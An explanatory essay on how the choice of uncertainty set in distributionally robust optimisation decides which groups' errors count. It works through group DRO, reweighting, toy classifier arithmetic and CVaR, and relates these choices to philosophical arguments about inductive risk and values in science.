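# Whose errors count when choosing an uncertainty set for robust training

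## What is an uncertainty set, and how does it decide whose errors count?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) fits a model to perform well under the worst of several possible populations, rather than under a single assumed one. The collection of populations is the uncertainty set, which some papers call the ambiguity set. The method developed in operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order if they know only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning, the unknown is usually the mix of cases a model will handle after training. Those cases are often people, so the choice of mixes to include in the set affects which people the model serves well.

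### Ordinary training and its worst-case alternative

A model takes an input $x$, such as a photograph or a loan application, and predicts a label $y$. A loss function $\ell$ scores the prediction: close to zero for a right answer, higher for a wrong one. A distribution is a full account of which pairs $(x, y)$ occur and how often. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

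$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model and $\Theta$ for all the settings they can take.

A low average error on the training data suggests low error on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that this assumption often fails in practice and that empirical risk minimization (ERM) then gives over-optimistic predictions. This failure, known as distribution shift, would occur, for example, if a hospital trained a model on last year's patients and used it in a town where the patients are older. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds that the average itself is unstable when there are few training examples.

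DRO replaces the single average with a maximum over many:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\big]$$

In the formula, $Q$ is one possible distribution of cases, and $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell]$ is the model's expected loss when cases come from $Q$. The uncertainty set is $\mathcal{Q}$. A model's worst-case loss is its highest expected loss under any $Q$ in the set, and training searches for the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

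Distributions outside $\mathcal{Q}$ do not affect the result. A model can fail badly on some group of people with little effect on its score, as long as every distribution in the set gives that group little weight. ERM is the special case in which $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the empirical distribution of the training data.

### Three ways to draw the set

The most general uncertainty sets contain every distribution within some distance of the training data, and the designer picks both the distance measure and the radius. Kuhn and colleagues describe two families of measure. A $\phi$-divergence compares probabilities case by case, so in its usual form a ball around the training sample contains only reweightings of that sample, which change how much each example counts but add no new ones. A Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution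 into another. *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses a ball of this kind, which can include uncollected cases that are close to collected ones. Both kinds of ball protect against a wide range of shifts, but according to Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, training may guard against implausible distributions and produce an overly pessimistic model.

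Sagawa and colleagues instead build the set from named groups. They treat the training distribution as a blend of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$ and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every possible blend, including those made up of a single group. In their Waterbirds data, for example, the groups are the four combinations of bird type (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). The expected loss under a blend is a weighted average of the group losses, so it never exceeds the largest group loss. If three groups have losses of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, the worst blend consists entirely of the third group. The maximum over infinitely many distributions therefore equals the maximum over the $m$ groups, and training with this set, called group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst-off group. Group DRO doesn't separately protect a subgroup with high loss inside a group with low average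 loss, because only the group's average enters the formula.

Mixtures of domains have the same geometry, but their components are sources of data, such as hospitals, countries or phones. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) studies how many devices or institutions can train one model without pooling their records. It treats the population of interest as an unknown mixture of the sources and looks for a model that does well on every mixture, or on every mixture within a restricted range. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) notes that sets of this shape are common in work on fairness and federated learning, but objects that the full set of mixtures provides no way to adjust the level of caution, so solutions can come out too conservative. A recent variant, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), allows this adjustment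 by mixing the sources' estimates of how labels depend on inputs and adding two radii that control the size of the set.

### Worst-case training as reweighted training

DRO is largely averaging with different weights, and those weights are a useful way to see whose errors count.

ERM also minimises a weighted sum of the sources' average losses, with each source weighted by its share of the sample. If three hospitals contribute 8,000, 1,500 and 500 records, their weights are 80%, 15% and 5%. *Agnostic Federated Learning* explicitly states the accompanying assumption that the people the model will serve come from the sources in those same proportions. In Waterbirds, the smallest group (waterbirds on land) has 56 of 4,795 training examples, so ERM gives its average loss a weight of about 1.2%. Whoever collected the data set these weights, deliberately or not. The weights are defensible if the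 sample is a fair draw from future users, because training with them then minimises the total expected loss.

The link with DRO comes from a theorem that Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, prove for models of any shape. Let the set consist of $K$ distributions, one per group, and write $C_k(w)$ for the expected loss on group $k$ of a model with parameters $w$. Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the worst-group loss, meaning that no small change to the model lowers it. Then, if the losses are differentiable at that point, there are weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$, none negative and summing to one, such that

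$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \nabla C_k(w^*) = 0$$

The gradient $\nabla C_k$ gives the direction in which group $k$'s loss rises fastest. The left-hand side is the gradient of the average loss on a training population with groups in proportions $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$. Where this gradient is zero, the model is at a stationary point, meaning that small changes to its parameters don't change the average loss to first order. A DRO solution is therefore a stationary point of ordinary training on some reweighted mixture of the groups, which is Theorem 1.

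To prove this, suppose no weighted average of the group gradients were zero. The set of all their weighted averages would then be a convex region that does not contain the origin, so a flat surface could separate the two. This means every group's loss would fall in some shared direction. A small step in that direction would lower the worst group's loss, which contradicts the assumption that $w^*$ was a local minimum.

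With two groups, the ratio of the weights is the rate at which the model class can trade one group's errors for the other's. At the solution, the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions, so any small change that helps one group hurts the other. If a small change lowers group B's loss by three units for every unit it adds to group A's, the weights that balance the two are 75% on A and 25% on B.

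People also compute DRO solutions by reweighting. In the simplest version of the algorithm that Słowik and Bottou discuss, each round adds another copy of the examples from the group on which the model does worst to the training set, then retrains the model.

The theorem's match between DRO and ordinary training is exact for convex losses, where every stationary point is a global minimum. Neural network losses are not convex, and Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, give a small counterexample. Two groups have losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, each with a tiny quadratic term added. The worst-group loss has a minimum at $w = 0$, where both losses are about 0.76. The fifty-fifty average is also stationary there, but at a local maximum, so ordinary training on that mixture would move away from the DRO solution. Słowik and Bottou expect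 this to be rare in large networks, because training tends to follow paths where the loss surface has almost no downward curvature, but they say a definitive statement would need more evidence.

A more practical limit applies to models large enough to fit every training example. Once the loss is near zero on every example, it is near zero under any weights, so neither DRO nor reweighting has much effect. The outcome then depends on regularisation, the methods that stop a model from fitting its data perfectly. Within these limits, the theorem applies to much more than named groups. A second result extends it to infinite sets under a technical condition that bounded data, such as images, always satisfy.

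Choosing an uncertainty set therefore amounts to choosing weights on people, but only indirectly. Under DRO the designer fixes the set and training determines the weights along with the errors, whereas under ERM the weights are known before training. The DRO weights depend on the loss function, the groups in the set and any baseline constants subtracted from the groups' losses. Nobody can know the right training mixture in advance, and Słowik and Bottou conclude that no training set is robust for all purposes.

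### Two classifiers and several averages

Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a toy problem. A majority group and a minority group each contain two classes of points. The line that best separates the classes differs between the groups, but the model, a linear support vector machine, has only one line for both. ERM produces a line that correctly classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. DRO over the two groups lowers the majority's accuracy to 83% and raises the minority's to 82%.

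The 2021 paper reports that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%. These figures are correct only if each group has half the weight, since $(97+58)/2 = 77.5$ and $(83+82)/2 = 82.5$. Słowik and Bottou never state how many points each group contains, but a minority group would have less than half the weight in an average over all points. If the training sample really had been split evenly, DRO would have beaten ERM on average error, which ERM is meant to minimise. This could happen only because a support vector machine minimises a substitute for the error rate rather than the error rate itself. More likely, the majority supplied more of the data and the reported average counted the groups equally. The 2022 version of the paper keeps the two classifiers but omits the averages.

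The same two classifiers give quite different averages under other weights:

| Weight on majority / minority | ERM classifier | DRO classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| 63 / 37 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 70 / 30 | 85.3% | 82.7% |
| 90 / 10 | 93.1% | 82.9% |

With 90% of the weight on the majority and 10% on the minority, the ERM classifier is ahead by more than ten points. The two classifiers tie when the majority has about 63% of the weight. Which one is better on average therefore depends on the weights chosen.

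Suppose 900 of 1,000 people are in the majority. The ERM classifier makes 27 errors on the majority and 42 on the minority, for a total of 69. The DRO classifier makes 153 and 18, for a total of 171. Moving from ERM to DRO therefore removes 24 errors in the minority and adds 126 in the majority, a little over five for each one removed. With 500 people in each group, the same move removes 120 errors in the minority and adds 70 in the majority. The two decision lines and the accuracy rates within each group are the same in both scenarios, and only the group sizes differ.

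The arithmetic gives the size of the tradeoff, but whether to make it depends on the setting. The DRO classifier can still be a reasonable choice at 90/10, because an error rate of 42% in a two-class problem is close to guessing, and in some settings no gain to the majority would justify it.

### How large should the set be?

The DRO classifier in the toy case is trained for the worst case over every blend of the two groups, including a population made up entirely of the minority. A designer could be less cautious and admit only blends in which the minority makes up between 10% and 30%, a kind of restriction that *Agnostic Federated Learning* allows. The worst admissible blend for either classifier is then the one with 30%. On that blend the ERM classifier is right 85.3% of the time and the DRO classifier 82.7%, so the ERM classifier is the more robust of the two. If the upper limit rises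 past 37%, the DRO classifier becomes the more robust. Training on the 10% to 30% range might produce a third classifier that beats both.

For sets drawn around the training data, the radius also determines how much each person's errors count. Suppose nine of ten people have a loss of 0 and one has a loss of 1, and we measure distance by the modified $\chi^2$, a standard $\phi$-divergence equal to half the average squared relative change in the weights. At radius 0, each person has a tenth of the weight and the expected loss is 0.10. The worst distribution in the set puts 16% of the weight on the person with a loss of 1 at radius 0.02, 40% at radius 0.5, and all of it at radius 4.5. Increasing the radius from 0 to 4.5 therefore moves the objective from the average loss to the largest individual loss.

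Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, turn this into a general account. For a decision $x$ and a small set of size $\varepsilon$ around the data,

$$\text{worst-case cost}(x) \;\approx\; \text{expected cost}(x) + g(\varepsilon) \times S(x)$$

where $g$ is an increasing function and $S$ is what they call worst-case sensitivity: how fast the expected cost rises as the true distribution drifts away from the assumed one. For smooth $\phi$-divergences, $S$ is the standard deviation of the costs, up to a constant. In the ten-person example the standard deviation is 0.3, and the worst-case loss is $0.10 + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} \times 0.3$, which gives 0.16 at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ as before.

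DRO then trades off low expected cost against low sensitivity, and $\varepsilon$ controls the balance between them. As $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, the solutions trace out a nearly Pareto-optimal frontier, where one can barely improve either quantity without worsening the other. Gotoh and colleagues say explicitly that no point on the frontier is the correct one; the choice depends on the decision-maker and the use.

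How much expected reward is lost to robustness varies a great deal between problems. Their main example is based on Scarf's newsvendor problem, in which a retailer orders stock before knowing demand. At $\varepsilon = 0.114$, expected profit falls from 13.2 to 10.3, or 22%, while sensitivity falls only from 211 to 190, about 10%. (The paper gives the reduction in sensitivity as 7.7%, which does not match its own figures.) The same three researchers had found a much better tradeoff in a portfolio problem in Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, where robustness cut the estimated variance of the investor's outcome by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. They also showed why a small amount of robustness $\delta$ tends to sacrifice little expected reward when rewards are concave. The variance falls roughly in proportion to $\delta$,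 while the bias that robustness introduces lowers expected reward only in proportion to $\delta^2$. The tradeoff gets worse as $\delta$ grows.

Common methods for picking the set's size still leave the designer to choose whose errors count. One is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. In the 2017 portfolio example, the conventional confidence levels all fell at the conservative end of the frontier, and Gotoh and colleagues know of no reason why such levels should correspond to good performance on new data. Another is to try several sizes and keep the one with the best average result on simulated new samples. For the portfolio, this gave a size of zero, meaning no robustness, which is unsurprising because the method already treats average performance as what counts.

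The shape of the set can matter more than its size. With ordinary optimisation, the retailer orders 24 units. With a $\chi^2$ set, the order rises to 44 because the costliest outcomes are those in which demand exceeds stock. With a set that caps how far the probability of any outcome may rise (at 45% in the example), the order falls to 18, which leaves the retailer more exposed to high demand than ordinary optimisation does. Both orders are robust with respect to their own sets, so describing a model as "robust" without naming the set omits most of the information.

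When the retailer accepts a lower average return in exchange for a smaller spread, it bears the loss and gets the benefit itself. When the outcomes are a model's errors on different people, those who lose accuracy are generally not those who gain it. In the toy case at 90/10, 126 people lose accuracy and 24 gain it.

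## Is the choice of set a question of fact or of value?

A designer can have two reasons for putting a distribution into the uncertainty set. On the evidence reading, it belongs there because the model might meet it in use. Kuhn and colleagues define the set this way, as the family of distributions consistent with the available structural or statistical information. On the claims reading, it belongs there because it describes people who have a claim to accurate predictions, even if they will never be more than a small part of the model's users.

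Questions of fact and value are easy to confuse here because they can lead to the same formula. A designer who cares only about average loss, but knows nothing about what share of the population each group will make up, prepares for the worst possible shares. As in group DRO, this designer minimises $\max_k C_k(\theta)$, where $C_k(\theta)$ is the model's expected loss on group $k$. A designer who knows the shares perfectly, but wants to do as well as possible by the worst-served group, minimises the same quantity.

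### What if the population were known?

To separate the readings, suppose the designer learned exactly which distribution the model would face, including each group's share and what the cases in each group look like. An evidence set would shrink to that single distribution, and the objective would become the ordinary average $\sum_k p^*_k C_k(\theta)$, where $p^*$ stands for the true shares. Kuhn and colleagues describe this shrinking for balls around the training data. If the data converge on the truth and the radius falls to zero as they accumulate, the robust problem becomes ordinary optimisation under the true distribution. A claims set would stay as it was, with $\max_k C_k(\theta)$ as the objective, because a clinic that learns that exactly 10% of its patients are deaf does not owe them any less.

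A drifting sensor is the purest case of an evidence set. Suppose a thermometer in a cold store may read up to two degrees too high or too low, and a model uses its readings to predict spoilage. The designer includes a distribution for every amount of drift in that range. If a technician then finds that the thermometer reads 0.7 degrees high, the designer can drop all the other distributions, and nobody has grounds to object.

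A clinic with an unknown patient mix is less clear-cut. Suppose the two classifiers from Słowik and Bottou's toy problem are diagnostic models, and the majority group is younger patients and the minority older ones. The ERM model is right for 97% of younger and 58% of older patients, and the DRO model for 83% and 82%. If older patients could make up anything from 10% to 60% of the clinic, the ERM model's average accuracy could be as low as 73.6%, while the DRO model's could be no lower than 82.4%, so a cautious designer would choose DRO. Now suppose the clinic counts its patients and finds that 20% are older. Average accuracy is then 89.2% for the ERM model and 82.8% for the DRO model, so uncertainty about the mix is no longer a reason to choose DRO. But the ERM model still misdiagnoses 42% of older patients, and a designer who hesitates to switch to it for that reason was relying, at least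 in part, on the claims reading.

If the designer knows the minority's share from the start and also knows what the cases in each group look like, the evidence set contains only one distribution, and any extra protection for the minority has to rest on a claim.

In practice, a group's share is much easier to estimate than its distribution. An error rate of 40% measured on 56 independent cases, the size of the smallest Waterbirds group, has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, compared with 0.65 points for 5,600 cases. An evidence set can therefore reasonably allow more room for error about small groups, which gives them some protection for purely factual reasons. This protection fades as more records of the group are collected, even if the model still serves the group badly.

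The test also shows which objections apply to which sets. Sagawa and colleagues' worry that training may guard against implausible distributions is a good objection to an evidence set, but it has little force against a claims set, because a designer can minimise the loss of a 10% minority without believing that the minority could ever make up the whole population. The harder question for a claims set is how much accuracy the other 90% should give up.

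### Unknown odds and badly served people

Economists have a separate defence of worst-case choice, based on unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg described such a case in 1961 with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are green or red. One has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. Most people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, and this typically holds whichever colour pays. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain this preference. If that probability is below one half, green is more likely than red, and people should prefer betting on green there to any bet on the known urn.

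In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a theory of such choices called maxmin expected utility, which Kuhn and colleagues count among the theoretical foundations of DRO. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2024) explains the theory through its axioms. Ordinary expected utility relies on an independence axiom: if someone prefers option $f$ to option $g$, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion should not reverse the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened this axiom and added one for ambiguity aversion, under which someone indifferent between $f$ and $g$ should find a mixture of the two at least as good as either. In the unknown urn, tossing a coin to decide which colour to back gives an even chance of winning whatever the proportion of each colour, so the mixture removes the ambiguity.

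From these axioms, along with some more technical ones, it follows that the person chooses as if they had a utility function $u$ and a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions, and valued each option at

$$V(f) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[u(f)]$$

If utility is the negative of loss, maximising $V$ is DRO. Suppose a winning bet is worth 1 and the person's set allows 30 to 70 red balls in the unknown urn. A bet on red from that urn is worth 0.3, and a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5.

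Bariletto and colleagues point out that the size of $\mathcal{Q}$ reflects both how much a person doesn't know and how much they dislike not knowing. Someone could choose a range of 30 to 70 because they have good evidence for it, or because they are very cautious even though they think 45 to 55 far more likely. An evidence set can therefore reflect an attitude as well as evidence. It still passes the full-knowledge test, because once someone has counted the balls, no uncertainty remains for them to dislike.

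That is also why ambiguity aversion can't replace concern for the badly served. Suppose everything is known about both groups in the earlier population of 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority. Maxmin expected utility then reduces to ordinary expected utility. If utility counts only correct answers, the ERM classifier is the better choice, with 69 errors to 171, and the minority's 42% error rate doesn't affect that choice. A designer could give the badly served extra weight in the utility function, but that would be a separate judgement, which aversion to unknown odds doesn't support. The thermometer is the reverse case, where the odds are unknown but no group is worse served than another.

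Kuhn and colleagues also cite psychology and neuroscience in support of the worst-case criterion. The amygdala, for example, is more active when people face unknown odds, and rhesus macaques shy away from ambiguous gambles for juice. This is decent evidence that the aversion is widespread, but not that it is wise. It also mostly concerns choosers who gamble on their own account, whereas the designer of a diagnostic model gambles with other people's health. (John Rawls and John Harsanyi both tried to connect the two situations by imagining a chooser who doesn't know which person they will be, and they reached opposite rules.)

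### How unlikely must a distribution be before it can be left out?

Even on the evidence reading, data rarely exclude a distribution completely. Someone has to decide when it is unlikely enough to ignore. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that decisions of this kind bring ethics into science itself. The argument, now known as the argument from inductive risk, has three premises and a conclusion:

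1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever fully verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

In Rudner's examples from quality control, we would want a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Statisticians commonly set significance levels at 5%, 1% or 0.3%, and Rudner quotes a textbook on the lack of any rigid theoretical justification for these levels.

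Leaving a distribution out of the set means accepting, for practical purposes, that the model will not meet it. Suppose that leaving out a distribution that does occur costs $L$, and guarding against one that doesn't occur costs $c$. To minimise expected cost, the designer should include the distribution whenever its probability exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c + L}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If the omission is 19 times as bad as needless caution, the threshold is 5%, and at 99 times it is 1%. A designer who ignores everything below 5% is therefore acting as if the ratio were 19, whether or not anybody has thought about it. The formula cannot supply $L$ and $c$, because they are its inputs. This fits the claim in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) that no formal method can resolve the trade-offs in scientific enquiry. The two errors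 may also harm different people. In the clinic, the omission harms older patients and the caution harms younger ones.

Rudner places the value judgment at the point when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds it much earlier, in the choice of method and the recording of data. Her main case is research on whether dioxins, a family of pollutants, cause cancer. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of female rats that became central to regulation. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the three tumour counts differ. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not agree, so they settled cases by majority vote. Counting a borderline growth as benign risks weak regulation that harms public health, while counting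 it as cancer risks needless costs to industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but livers at higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, which could reveal the dose.

Regulators who read the final count never see these decisions. Similarly, a designer who draws an uncertainty set around a table of diagnoses inherits the doctors' decisions about borderline cases. Small samples are also a problem. The Dow study had about 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, and a two-year study with 200 rats costs roughly $3 million. A hospital with 50 records from some group could not detect a one-point rise in the error rate for that group either.

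Douglas argues that values can help us decide how much risk of error to accept, but cannot count as evidence for what is true. A wish to serve older patients well is therefore no reason to believe that more of them will come to the clinic, though it can be a reason to demand stronger evidence before assuming that they won't.

### Can a designer hand over a model the way a scientist reports a probability?

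In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replies to Rudner by rejecting the first premise. He considers the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. No single verdict suits both, and applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the verdict is then wrong for every less demanding use. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet weigh the consequences of error for themselves.

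Rudner had anticipated this reply, and answered that reporting a probability of $p$ means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is $p$. Jeffrey responded that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. But he conceded that his own view might face fatal difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and it differs greatly from ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

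Isaac Levi also defended the neutrality of science, but he rejected Jeffrey's argument for it. *Philosophy of Science on the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) reports Levi's view that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a hypothesis is different from choosing to act on it. On this view, a scientist committed to the rules of scientific inference does not need to make further value judgments, although Levi left open whether those rules set the same threshold for everyone. Audi defends a similar distinction using Rudner's own example of a drug. A scientist can accept that the drug is non-toxic and still decline to support its general use before further tests.

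Neither defence carries over easily to a trained model. People can accept a hypothesis without acting on it, but training a model means choosing particular parameters, which already fix a trade-off between groups. A clinic that receives the ERM classifier can't recover the DRO classifier from it. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele) revives Rudner's conclusion for science advisers, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate their results. In robust training that form is a fitted model, which is much closer to the vaccination than to the probability.

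Many models, however, output a probability for each patient, and the clinic can choose its own cut-off for treatment. If the model is flexible enough, and the data plentiful enough, for these probabilities to be right for every kind of patient, no group loses accuracy so that another can gain it, and Jeffrey's division of labour works well. It fails when the model is too limited to fit every group well. In the toy problem, where both groups share one line, changing the cut-off shifts the line without rotating it, so the clinic can't correct a line whose angle is wrong for its patients.

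Jeffrey also mentions the option of making a separate decision for each use. For models, this would mean training several with different sets, publishing each one's errors, and letting whoever operates the model choose. But *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that a score on test data estimates a model's expected error only for the distribution that the data came from. The toy classifiers' averages changed with the mix of groups, so the clinic can learn little from a single figure unless its own mix is similar. Publishing separate figures for each group solves this problem, although somebody still has to pick the groups.

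### When the data identify only a range

Jeffrey's scientist needs a probability to report, but sometimes the evidence doesn't support one. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) objects to Rudner's first premise for a different reason, arguing that when several hypotheses fit the evidence, a decision-maker can keep them all and choose an action that is reasonable across all of them. Manski's field, partial identification, studies how far data and credible assumptions can narrow the range of hypotheses when more data of the same kind would not narrow it further.

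Missing records are the simplest case. Suppose a clinic learns whether its diagnosis was right for 80% of patients, and 10% of those diagnoses were wrong. The other 20% of patients never return. Their error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between $0.8 \times 0.10 = 8\%$ and $8\% + 20\% = 28\%$. The range is as wide as the share of missing patients, so having ten times as many patients with the same dropout rate would not narrow it. The clinic could assume that the missing patients have the same error rate as the others, which gives exactly 10%, but Manski considers such assumptions rarely credible for non-experimental data.

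A set that stays wide as data accumulate isn't necessarily protecting anybody's claim. The balls that Kuhn and colleagues describe can shrink as the sample grows, while Manski's range stays the same width until someone traces the missing patients. Both would disappear under full knowledge, so both are evidence sets by the full-knowledge test.

An assumption can narrow a range when the data alone can't. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If we assume that all three groups of patients have the same chance, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, where the ranges overlap. This range is much narrower, but only as credible as the assumption. Researchers who share the same values can still disagree about such an assumption.

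Manski proposes that society should specify the welfare function, which says how good each outcome is, and researchers should specify the state space, which lists the possible truths. DRO usually packs both into a single uncertainty set. A designer who wanted to keep them apart could write

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{E}} \; W\big(C_1(\theta; P), \dots, C_m(\theta; P)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ contains the distributions that the evidence leaves open and $W$ says how to combine the groups' losses under each one. $W$ might be the average weighted by population share, or the largest loss. When the clinic counts its patients, $\mathcal{E}$ shrinks and $W$ does not change. The division is cleaner on paper than in practice, since somebody still has to decide which distributions are credible enough for $\mathcal{E}$, and Rudner's argument applies to that decision. But it does let people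 argue about the patient mix and about what older patients are owed as separate questions.

The outer maximum over $\mathcal{E}$ is a further choice, which Manski's division assigns to neither side. Suppose treatment A saves between 50% and 60% of patients and treatment B between 40% and 90%. Maximin picks A because its worst case is better. Minimax regret compares each treatment with the best one available in each possible state of the world. Choosing A forgoes up to 40 percentage points of survival (if A saves 50% and B would have saved 90%), and choosing B up to 20, so minimax regret picks B. If the planner can split the patients, minimax regret assigns two-thirds of them to B and the rest to A, which caps the regret at about 13 points. Manski regards both criteria as reasonable and says that neither choice can be called optimal.

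Jeffrey was more critical of minimax, the version of maximin that minimises the largest expected loss. Abraham Wald had shown that, under weak conditions, minimax amounts to minimising expected loss under the least favourable probabilities. Those probabilities depend on the chooser's own losses, so two people with the same evidence but different values would each act as if the probabilities were the worst ones for them. Jeffrey therefore considered minimax too cautious as a general rule. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said that no one had yet explained when.

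## Who is protected when no groups are named?

The clinic can debate what it owes older patients only if it records patients' ages, and many organisations hold no such demographic records. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion, and that only 14% of teenage users share their full profiles on Meta. A designer who can't name the groups can still choose an uncertainty set that covers every group above a certain size.

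### Covering every group above a certain size

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the worst-served fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The matching uncertainty set contains every reweighting of the $n$ training cases that gives no case more than $1/(\alpha n)$ of the total weight:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

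Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on case $i$ and $q_i$ is its weight. With 1,000 cases and $\alpha$ = 10%, the cap is 1/100, so the worst weighting divides all the weight equally among the 100 cases with the highest losses.

With this set, CVaR is an upper bound on the mean loss of every group with at least $\alpha n$ members, including groups that nobody has named. If a group has $m \ge \alpha n$ members, its mean loss is a weighted average that gives each member a weight of $1/m$ and everyone else zero. Since $1/m \le 1/(\alpha n)$, this weighting is in the set. CVaR is the maximum over the set, so the group's mean loss can't exceed it. The proof doesn't depend on who the members are, so the bound also covers combinations of that size that the designer never thought of, such as older deaf women.

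The CVaR level $\alpha$ determines how small a group can be and still be covered. If 5% of people have a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0, CVaR at 10% is only 0.5, half the small group's loss. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest two ways to choose $\alpha$. A designer who wants a model to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin well for patients aged 50 or older of every race could set $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest such group, which is 5% in their data. Alternatively, the designer can fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which CVaR stays below it.

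A $\chi^2$ ball gives a similar guarantee. We can turn the whole population into a group with share $\alpha$ by multiplying the group's weights by $1/\alpha$ and setting all others to zero. The modified $\chi^2$ distance is then $\frac{1}{2}(1/\alpha - 1)$, or 4.5 for a group of 10%, the same radius at which all the weight fell on one person in the earlier ten-person example. A ball of this radius also contains the entire CVaR set, so its worst-case loss is at least as high as CVaR. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove the same inequality with a larger radius, $\frac{1}{2}(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which is 40.5 for a group of 10%. The guarantee doesn't need such a large radius, which lets all the weight fall on as little as 1.2% of the cases.

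### When badly served users leave

The use of these sets to protect unnamed groups goes back to Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They consider a service, such as a speech recogniser, that its owner keeps retraining on data from its current users. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users in one round, the expected number in the next is

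$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}} = \lambda_k \, \nu(C_k) + b_k$$

where $\nu(C_k)$ is the fraction of users who stay when their group's loss is $C_k$, and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals. Higher losses drive more people away, which leaves the group with less data and less weight in the next round of training.

The two classifiers from Słowik and Bottou's toy problem show how large the effect can be. Suppose $b$ new users from each group arrive every round, and the fraction who stay equals the model's accuracy on their group. Each group settles at $b/(1 - \text{accuracy})$ users. With ERM's accuracies of 97% and 58%, the groups settle at about $33b$ and $2.4b$, so the worse-served group makes up half of the arrivals but only 7% of the users. With DRO's accuracies of 83% and 82%, it makes up 49% of the users. But ERM has about three times as many users in total, so a company that cares only about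 its user count has no reason to switch to DRO.

Even a service that starts out fair can become unfair. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, the model outputs a single number $\theta$ for two groups whose correct values are $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is the squared error. If the groups are equal in size, ERM picks $\theta = 0$ and each group has a loss of 1. If chance then makes one group larger by a small fraction $\delta$ and the other smaller by the same fraction, ERM moves $\theta$ a distance $\delta$ towards the larger group. That group's loss falls to about $1 - 2\delta$, while the other's rises to about $1 + 2\delta$. If the fraction of users who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, the imbalance in the next round is about $(3/e)\,\delta \approx 1.10\,\delta$. It grows by about 10% a round, and the model ends up serving mainly one group.

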